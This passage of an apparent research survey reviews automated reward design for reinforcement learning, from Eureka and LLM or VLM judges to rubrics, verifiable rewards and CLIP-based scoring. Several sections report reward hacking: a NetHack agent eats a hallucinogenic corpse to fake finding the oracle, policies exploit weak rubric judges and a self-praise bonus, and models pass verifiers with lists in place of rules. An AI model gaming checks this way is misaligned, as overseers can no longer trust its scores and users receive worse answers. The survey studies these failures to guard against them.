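Eureka automates much of the work of writing a reward, but it still needs a human-written measure of success to choose among the candidates. In its cabinet task, the measure is 1 if the cabinet's position variable exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise, much like the simplest reward for the drawer. Eureka then searches for a reward that makes this known goal easier to learn. Reward shaping has the same purpose, but Eureka's programs need not be potential-based, so only the success measure keeps the search from choosing a reward that trains a different behavior.

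Any gap in the measure can therefore affect the final policy. One Eureka task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the measure only checks that the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so a policy that holds the kettle there without pouring gets a perfect score. In another task, DoorOpenInward, the description given to GPT-4 is about closing an open door, but the measure rewards opening it, as the task's name suggests. When the description and the measure conflict, the search keeps the program that does best on the measure.

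A measure can also be correct but incomplete. For a simulated humanoid trained to run as fast as possible, the measure was forward speed. Ma and colleagues trained a second humanoid with a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replaced the automatic feedback and GPT-4 wrote one program per round. They showed videos of both to 20 people, and a large majority preferred the second humanoid, which ran a little more slowly but had a steadier gait that looked safer.

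In REvolve, a 2025 system by Hazra and colleagues, people evaluate the policies' behaviour throughout the search, and a language model uses their feedback to change and recombine a population of reward programs. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* points out that this makes complaints such as "too aggressive" easy to express, but the search then depends on the quality and consistency of the human evaluations. Relying on human feedback also brings back much of the human effort that Eureka was designed to save.

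### Letting the model rank the results

Zeng and colleagues replaced the human evaluations with a language model's rankings. GPT-4 first writes a reward program with adjustable weights and other parameters. After a period of training, the system collects several attempts and describes the end of each one in text, using the quantities that appear in the reward. GPT-4 ranks the attempts, and the system searches for parameter values that bring the reward's ranking closer to GPT-4's, using the Bradley–Terry model from human preference learning. The method works like learning from preference comparisons, except that GPT-4 is the rater and has also chosen the features.

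This corrected a real version of the drawer problem. When the weight for reaching was high and the weight for pulling was low, the robot learned to keep touching the handle, because clumsy pulling often broke contact and reduced its reward. GPT-4 ranked attempts higher if the drawer had moved further, so the system gradually raised the weight for pulling. On a chair-pushing task, adjusting the numbers raised the success rate from 61 to 84 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent for the expert's reward.

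The method still needs a human-written measure of success, though that measure has a smaller role than in Eureka. When the rankings agree but the success rate is below a threshold (50 per cent for one learning algorithm and 10 per cent for another), GPT-4 suggests which numbers to raise or lower. The success rate also determines when the process can stop early.

Zeng and colleagues reported that their method reached success rates of 100 per cent on a door and 95 per cent on a pair of scissors, two difficult tasks on which Eureka stayed near zero. For the door, their method also used about 18,000 tokens of language-model input and output, compared with nearly 1.3 million for Eureka. But in this comparison, Eureka's policies trained for only five epochs (rounds of training updates) before each round of feedback, and the researchers say visible progress often took hundreds or thousands. The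 result is therefore weak evidence against Eureka with full training runs.

### Better searches and better models

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes several later systems that try to waste fewer training runs. ORSO gives more training time to candidates that look promising early. CARD avoids training a full policy after every revision by using checks that take less compute. LaRes recalculates the rewards of old attempts under each new program, which lets it reuse data and policies. R* searches separately for the structure of the reward and for its numerical parameters.

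RF-Agent, a 2026 system by Gao and colleagues, arranges reward programs in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which one to improve next. Unlike Eureka, it can return to an older program that still looks promising. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the separate terms of successful rewards in a pool. A language model adds, rewrites or removes terms, and the system weights each term using the language model's assessment and how closely the term's value tracked the policy's performance during training. If none of the new versions comes close to the best earlier result, the system returns to the previous pool.

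Liu and colleagues compared the three systems on 17 simulated tasks. Each system used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 80 training runs per task.

| Result | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on 7 locomotion and single-robot tasks (expert reward = 1) | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Average success on 10 two-handed tasks | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Success at opening a cabinet | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
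| Success at stacking blocks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Number of tasks with the best result | 8 | 3 | 6 |

MLREF's averages were 25 and 7 per cent higher than the next best system's, but Eureka's 2023 search still won the most tasks. RF-Agent had a perfect score on the kettle task, but under Eureka's measure that only requires the spout to reach the bucket.

The choice of language model made a larger difference than the pool. On three tasks, MLREF with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, kept 41 per cent of its original performance on average. With the newer model but without the pool, it kept 73 per cent. Better models may therefore improve these systems at least as much as better search methods do. Even with a better model, all three systems in this comparison need people to write a success measure beforehand.

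### What a program can't score

A reward program can only use quantities that the computer can measure. A simulator stores exactly how far a drawer has opened, but a real kitchen has no such variable. Training in simulation avoids this problem for the reward, although a policy that relies on object positions still needs them in the real world. Xie and colleagues estimated these positions with a depth camera and a model that finds the outlines of objects. Yu and colleagues used an object detector and a printed marker on the table. The simulator must also model everything the reward should depend on. For example, a reward program can't directly penalise scratches on the furniture if the simulator doesn't model them.

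Other qualities are visible but hard to put into a formula. Yu and colleagues give the example "walk gracefully", and suggest that users might show the system a video of what they want. A language model could turn the phrase into limits on joint speed and body tilt, but a walk can stay within those limits and still look awkward. A person watching the robot could object, as in REvolve, but the model would have to guess which quantities to change. A model could instead judge the behaviour without a formula.

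Long tasks are difficult because the useful reward changes along the way. The preset terms in Language to Rewards do not change over time, so a user who wanted a robot to put an apple in a drawer gave the instructions one after another. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 separated approaching, grasping and lifting more clearly when it had an example program to follow. Without one, it tended to add the rewards for all the stages together, which worked less well. Eureka taught a simulated hand to spin a pen in two steps. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then practised the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A hand trained on the spin from the start did not complete a single turn.

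Feedback on long tasks also has to cover what happens before the final state. In Zeng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 ranks attempts by their final state, so it can't tell whether a robot walked in an S-shape or a straight line to the same place. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes a recent system, Reward Design Agent, in which a vision-language model instead examines videos of the policy, finds the stage at which it fails, and uses this to revise the code.

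## Can a model's judgement, a rubric or an automatic check replace human comparisons?

Someone might want an agent that negotiates their salary to be stubborn or versatile, but these styles are easier to recognise than to write as a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to recognise them.

GPT-3 can judge whether an agent's behaviour meets a user's aim. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the aim and a text version of what the agent did. Users can state the aim in words or show it with a few examples. A small program turns GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent trains on that reward.

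In the longest task, an agent called Alice negotiates with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. There were four negotiating styles, such as stubborn, in which Alice keeps repeating the same proposal. For each style, the researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation, but no definition of the style. They kept precise definitions for measuring the results. GPT-3's verdicts matched these definitions 90 per cent of the time on average. A small model trained on the same three examples matched them 50 per cent of the time and needed hundreds more examples to equal GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts showed the right style 80 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for agents trained on the definitions.

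GPT-3 could also judge outcomes from a concept alone. The researchers gave it simple two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked which outcomes met a given aim, such as equality or the highest total welfare. It got 61 per cent of these questions right, compared with 19 per cent when the prompt mentioned no aim. Its accuracy fell for most concepts when the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the actions, perhaps because its training data included the standard versions of the games. Its definition of Rawlsian fairness, which favours the outcome that is best for the worst-off player, was only partly right.

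Ten people also each chose a style for their own agent, such as "polite", and labelled three negotiations. They later rated how well the resulting agent matched their style at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the opposite labels. The labels clearly made a difference, but this comparison is a weak test because the second agent was trained to do the opposite of what people wanted.

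### Comparing messages from a dungeon

A single verdict gives an agent little guidance if an attempt lasts thousands of steps, as it does in NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built a denser reward from the short messages that appear on 10 to 20 per cent of the game's screens, such as "The door opens." Their method has three phases:

1. The language model Llama 2 reads pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the better one, or neither.
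2. A small network learns a reward for each message from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. A new agent trains on this reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

Llama 2 runs only before the new agent starts to play, so it doesn't slow down training. The researchers also divided the reward for a message by the number of times it had appeared in the current attempt, raised to a power. If that power is 1, a message worth 1 point earns 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, so an agent gains less each time it opens the same door.

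In Motif, an agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down to levels where the monsters were too strong for it, while the other killed more monsters and lived longer. Llama 2 tended to prefer events that usually lead to progress, such as a door opening. Motif's reward, like GPT-3's judgements about water, is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

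Such guidance went wrong in one task, where the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent got 50 points when the software detected the oracle nearby. Given both this reward and Llama 2's, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Then it stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, and the software recorded a success.

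Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. Llama 2's reward had made the agent good enough at surviving to exploit a flaw in the task's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because the two rewards produced bad behaviour only in combination. When they reworded Llama 2's prompt with little change in meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

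### Comparing pictures

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to compare images, because a robot's camera, unlike NetHack, doesn't provide captions. While a simulated robot practises, the system stores camera images and draws random pairs. The vision-language model first describes how well each image meets a one-sentence goal, then uses this description to pick the better image or marks the pair as having no clear difference. The system discards the undecided pairs, trains a reward model on the rest, and uses it to rescore all the robot's past experience. It repeats this cycle so that the comparisons reflect the policy's current behaviour.

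Learning from the model's comparisons of images worked at least as well as learning from comparisons based on the simulator's own reward on six of seven tasks, including opening a drawer. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the simulator's reward included points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The model's comparisons also worked better than asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, most of those scores were 0, and the reward model apparently learned to predict 0 for everything.

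The model made many errors in its comparisons, especially when two images showed similar progress, but it was right more often than wrong on every task. The learned reward also went up and down while an expert steadily completed the task, but the robot still learned from it.

Wang and colleagues assume that an image or short sequence of images shows how well the task is going. In the drawer task, they made the robot invisible in the images to focus the model on the drawer. The reward could therefore depend on how far the drawer had opened but not on how the arm had opened it. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a later system that trains the policy directly on a model's comparisons.

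### Written principles

The best-known replacement for human raters in language-model training came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model criticised its own answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. After four rounds per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

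In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model compares them under a randomly drawn principle. One principle favours what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The label is the relative probability that the judging model gives each answer, so 0.6 for "(A)" and 0.2 for "(B)" becomes 75 per cent for A. A reward model then learns from 182,831 of these labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the method replaced only some of the human comparisons.

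The researchers also had the judging model write out its reasoning before it chose. This made it assign nearly all the probability to one answer, and assistants trained on such confident labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probability in each label to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better.

In tests with human raters, the new assistants were almost never evasive, and they were less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. But the difference can't be credited to model judgement alone, because Anthropic had also changed its aim. The older human labels tended to favour evasive answers, while raters in the new tests had instructions to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections. Writing new principles to suit a new aim is much quicker than collecting new labels.

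Bai and colleagues also argue that principles make training more transparent, because 16 sentences are easier to read than tens of thousands of labels are to summarise. However, the judging model still has to work out what an ethical person would say about each request, and people can't tell from the principles how it will do so. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts, although none of the principles required this. The researchers reduced the harshness by rewriting some of the principles.

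Judging models also have biases, such as favouring their own writing or answers in a particular position (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes some precautions. To train a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear average difference and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. For safety, DeepSeek trained a second reward model to score new answers, using 106,000 answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to the company's written guidelines.

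### Rubrics

General principles can't list the facts that a good answer to a particular medical question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. The rubrics contain 7.5 criteria on average. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

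r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

In one example, a 65-kilogram patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two hypothetical answers, using the weights from the paper's experiments. One shows the calculation and recommends all 780, and the other consists only of "about 150 over four hours".

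| Criterion | Weight | 780 units, with working | 150 units, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood measurement | 0.3 | No | No |
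| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.19** |

The dangerous answer scores higher because points for good working make up for a dose five times too large. A designer could prevent this by giving no reward unless the dose is safe, but would first have to realise that the dose matters that much.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, leaving the weighting to the judge. This method worked best overall. The weights seemed to matter little, since removing the importance labels in one test raised the final score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. Generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

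The researchers used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They evaluated it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
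| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics added 12 points over a single overall score, but a reference answer without a rubric added nearly 8. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Turning this information into a list added about 4 more points. A model given a reference answer could write rubrics about as useful as a physician's.

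HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so the trained model could have benefited from learning that judge's mistakes. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't have this problem. The gain there over training on a single overall score was up to 7 per cent, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

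### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a policy's progress comes from its judge's mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen models on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers. Of the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check, the researchers calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

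| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credit that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, most of what the policy eventually learned to get credit for was wrong. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. A policy trained with a better judge was still improving at the end of training.

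Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. A judge could make the first kind of mistake with the fourth criterion in the bicarbonate rubric, because the dangerous answer shows the steps to 780 but never reduces the dose. That would raise the answer's reward from 0.32 to 0.45.

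A perfect judge wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric can be incomplete. The strong judges preferred the trained model to the one it started from when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original without them. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a policy can raise its score by adding claims, even if some are false.

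Policies also learn to exploit a judge's stylistic biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers that praise themselves. A small Qwen model discovered the bias in six of eight experiments. When trained on instruction-following, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. It discovered a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then made the feature more common. On medical questions, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

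Developers can look for signs of this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. A constant gap may just mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the weaker judge. The paper's method, rubric dropout, leaves out some criteria at random at every step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

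### Checking the answer with a program

A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", needs no judging model if a program can check the answer. The simplest reward for the drawer robot, which is 1 when the middle drawer opens, is an example. Such verifiable rewards existed before 2025, but *DeepSeek-R1* showed how much a language model could learn from them and made them central to training reasoning models.

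DeepSeek's researchers gave a pretrained model mathematics, programming and logic problems. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. The team avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

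The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the starting model must already solve some of the problems.

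The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how to reason.

It also wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since neither reward covered readability. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also trained the final model, DeepSeek-R1, on examples of readable reasoning and on the learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. It used these learned rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

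In this last round of training, scores on mathematics and programming rose only slightly, while the score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges open-ended answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of this gain may come from the model learning to suit ArenaHard's style of judging, because DeepSeek-V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format when it compared answers for the helpfulness reward.

### What a check leaves out

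Flattery can't sway an automatic check, but the check may test less than its designer intended. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed which trains go east instead. These lists passed because the check only tested whether each train got the right label. The researchers then applied each answer to an equivalent puzzle with the parts renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of names does not. Models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o, did not submit lists in place of rules.

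The same problem occurs with code, where a program can pass the available tests and still fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points this out and proposes checking a sample of answers more carefully and using the results to correct training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the checker before training, looking for faults such as accepting printed text as proof that a program works.

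Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a model can get full reward for a correct answer reached through a mistake. Rubrics can cover some of what the check misses. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise faulty steps in mathematics, and one project got better results by combining automatic checks with rubrics than by using either alone. But adding rubrics means relying on a judging model again, and that model makes errors.

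### What people still supply

All these methods need fewer human comparisons because people make more general decisions, which a model or a program then applies to each case.

| Method | What people supply | What the model or program fills in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's verdicts | A description or a few explained examples | What the style means in a new negotiation |
| Motif | A prompt with a few hints about the game | Which events count as progress |
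| RL-VLM-F | A one-sentence goal | Which scene is closer to it |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, and human comparisons for helpfulness | What counts as harmful in each conversation |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Reference answers, or the rubric itself | Often the criteria, and always whether an answer meets them |
| Automatic checks | Problems with known answers or tests | Only whether the result passes |

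A badly worded principle can affect thousands of labels, and a faulty test affects every answer it checks, whereas a rater's careless choice spoils only one comparison. The exact wording matters more in some cases than in others. Rewording one prompt made Motif's agent search for the oracle instead of hallucinating it. But when Kwon and colleagues replaced "stubborn" with synonyms and changed the examples, GPT-3 still labelled negotiations better than the small trained model. The quality of the explanations made the most difference.

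People are also still needed to check whether the substitute works. Bai and colleagues had human raters compare their finished assistants. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their three strong judges against human graders and found that the judges agreed with the graders about as much as human graders agree with one another.

Automatic checks have come closest to replacing human comparisons, but only for problems whose results a program can test. DeepSeek's researchers say it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. For those tasks, they used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

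## How does an unmodified vision-language model score what an agent does?

RL-VLM-F used a vision-language model (VLM) to compare camera images, then trained a separate reward model on the comparisons. Other methods skip that training and compute the reward directly from the VLM's output. Researchers call these rewards zero-shot because the VLM isn't trained on examples of the task.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

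The first such rewards used CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both on captioned images, so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align in direction, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

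Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as the whole reward. Write g for the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and x for the embedding of the camera image in state s, both rescaled to length 1. Then

R(s) = g · x

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on this reward. The method, VLM-RM, assumes that a scene that resembles the sentence is a scene the user wants. But an image can also resemble a sentence more or less because of its background or lighting, which the user probably doesn't care about.

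To reduce such effects, the researchers added a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". If b is its embedding, the line through b and g represents the change from an ordinary scene to the desired one. The adjusted reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ · | α · p + (1 − α) · x − g |²

where p is the point on that line closest to x, and α sets how far to move the image towards the line. With α = 0, this is the plain similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line counts.

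Suppose embeddings had three numbers, with g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "a chest with its middle drawer open" and b = (0.8, −0.6, 0) for "a chest of drawers". Only the second number changes along the line between them, so p = (0.8, y, 0), where y is the second number in the image's embedding.

| Image | Embedding x | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer fully open, deep shadow | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
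| Drawer half open, even light | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Plain similarity gives the half-open drawer a higher score because of the shadow in the other image. Moving the images halfway to the line is enough to reverse the order. But α = 1 would discard everything else that lies off the line, which might include the fact that the arm had opened the top drawer by mistake. Rocamonde and colleagues couldn't be sure that the line captured everything relevant, so they tuned α and found that most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

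### Kneeling, splits and crossed arms

The researchers first tried two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. They removed the rule that ends an attempt when the pole falls, because with that rule any positive reward would teach the agent to keep the pole up. CLIP's reward was enough to solve the pole problem without the rule. It worked for the car only after they gave the plain line drawing of the hill a realistic texture.

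The main test used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each described in one sentence. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, side splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
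| Standing on one leg | 0% |

Nobody had a formula for most of these poses, so succeeding at all five with a sentence for each was a striking result in 2023. Success also depended on how the scene looked. The robot knelt in only 36 per cent of attempts with the simulator's original colours. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100. CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures, which the standard simulator doesn't closely resemble.

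Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that this robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or even impossible. The other two failures probably came from the reward. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and CLIP apparently couldn't distinguish the two well enough. Adding the baseline sentence did not help with any of the three.

### Larger models and a list of alternatives

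The kneeling experiment also compared four sizes of CLIP. Agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest always did. Yet the rewards became steadily better at separating images of kneeling from other images as model size increased. The sudden jump in success makes it hard to predict from a reward's accuracy alone when an agent will start to learn.

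Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar trend in a simulated house, where an agent had to find, lift and place objects. Larger models, in a range from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards, and the agents trained on those rewards did better on the true measure of success. They never saw the true score fall while CLIP's reward kept rising, though they note that this holds only for the amount of training they did.

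Their reward is 1 or 0 instead of a similarity. CLIP compares the image with every goal on a list, and the system converts the similarities into probabilities using the Boltzmann formula, with similarity in place of reward. A large β turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. The reward is 1 if the probability of the user's goal exceeds a threshold.

The reward therefore depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose the user wants the middle drawer open, but the image shows an open top drawer. The image's similarity is 0.30 to "top drawer open", 0.28 to "middle drawer open" and 0.25 to "all drawers closed". With β = 100, the user's goal gets a probability of 12 per cent, and the robot rightly gets no reward. If "top drawer open" were not on the list, the user's goal would get 95 per cent, and the image would probably count as a success. Baumli and colleagues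 avoided this problem by using the set of goals that were possible in each environment.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a simulated Android phone, where the agent had to open apps, prompts like "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". The researchers suggest this is because CLIP's training captions describe what a picture shows and seldom give commands.

Both groups expected better models to give better rewards, and they were largely right, but the models that now do best answer questions instead of comparing embeddings. Embedding similarity is still used mainly because it takes little enough compute to run at every step. *Reward-Zero* (2026) uses it, after a small test in which CLIP recognised forward progress in 13 of 18 cases. A method based on written captions recognised it in 12, and its captions sometimes described a peg as "partially inserted"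 when it was lying on the table.

### What a single image cannot show

Some of CLIP's mistakes come from representing a whole scene as a single direction. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised CLIP whose embeddings are all in the best possible places. It proves that if such a model represents basic content correctly, it can't also correctly represent which property belongs to which object, where things are, or negation. The proof starts by showing that the best embedding for a picture of two objects points along the sum of their separate embeddings. A sum is the same in either order, so it can record that a picture contains a cup and a plate but not which is on top. An open middle drawer differs from an open top drawer only in position, so making CLIP larger may not be enough to tell them apart reliably.

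A model that read one image perfectly would still miss whatever happened earlier. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, collected more than 4,000 videos of household, Minecraft and real-world tasks to test whether models can follow a sequence of events. In one video, somebody puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks up the fork. In another, the person picks up the fork, puts it back and turns on the water. The researchers gave CLIP each video as the average of 32 image embeddings. An average doesn't depend on order, so CLIP could not use the order of events.

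CLIP and ViCLIP, a related model for video, recognised objects well. They were worse at telling whether something was open or closed, and poor at judging whether an action had happened, such as whether somebody had heated a banana or just left it in a microwave that was off. GPT-4o, a stronger model that saw 16 frames in sequence, could partly follow the order of events, but its score fell by about half for sequences of eight actions.

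The final image can also lack the evidence needed to judge success. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to hit the enter key. The only sign of success is a small change on a screen, which the last frame doesn't show. A gripper hovering just above the key looks almost the same as one that has pressed it.

### Shuffled frames

A vision-language model (VLM) that accepts many images can judge the whole video, but simply asking it how complete the task is in each frame works badly. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that a VLM given the frames in order tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. The model can guess from a frame's position in the video without looking closely at what the frame shows.

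Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this clue:

1. The system selects 30 frames from the video.
2. It shows the VLM the first frame of the video and states that the task is 0 per cent complete there.
3. It presents the frames in random order and asks for a short description and a completion percentage for each.
4. It puts the percentages back in chronological order.

The first frame has to stay in place because many videos look just as plausible backwards. Without it, the model might be unable to determine whether the drawer started open or shut. The model writes its percentages one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones. When the researchers asked about each frame separately, the answers were too inconsistent to use.

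Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC) to measure the quality of the model's scores. VOC is the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the scores always rise, about 0 if they are unrelated to time and −1 if they always fall. For five frames with scores of 0, 20, 40, 30 and 90, where one pair is reversed, VOC is 0.9. A model that just counted upwards would get 1 if the frames were in order, so VOC means little unless they are shuffled. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that even with shuffling, VOC doesn't show whether a score tracks success.

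With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the VLM, GVL had an average VOC of 0.74 on RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, compared with −0.08 when the model saw one frame at a time. Across 50 collections of robot videos, average VOC ranged from −1 to 0.81. Low values often came from videos with blocked camera views or robots that moved at random, so the researchers also used VOC to find poor data. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median VOC was 0.12. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised it to 0.37, and videos of people doing the task also helped.

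Ma and colleagues then used the scores to train real robots. The robots learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by trial and error, with more weight on the steps after which GVL's score rose. Compared with ordinary imitation, this improved success rates on four of seven tasks and left one unchanged. On the other two, success rates fell, from 6 to 4 out of 10 for opening a drawer and from 7 to about 4.7 out of 10 for removing gears. The overhead camera did not show these two tasks in enough detail, and both had a VOC below 0.2.

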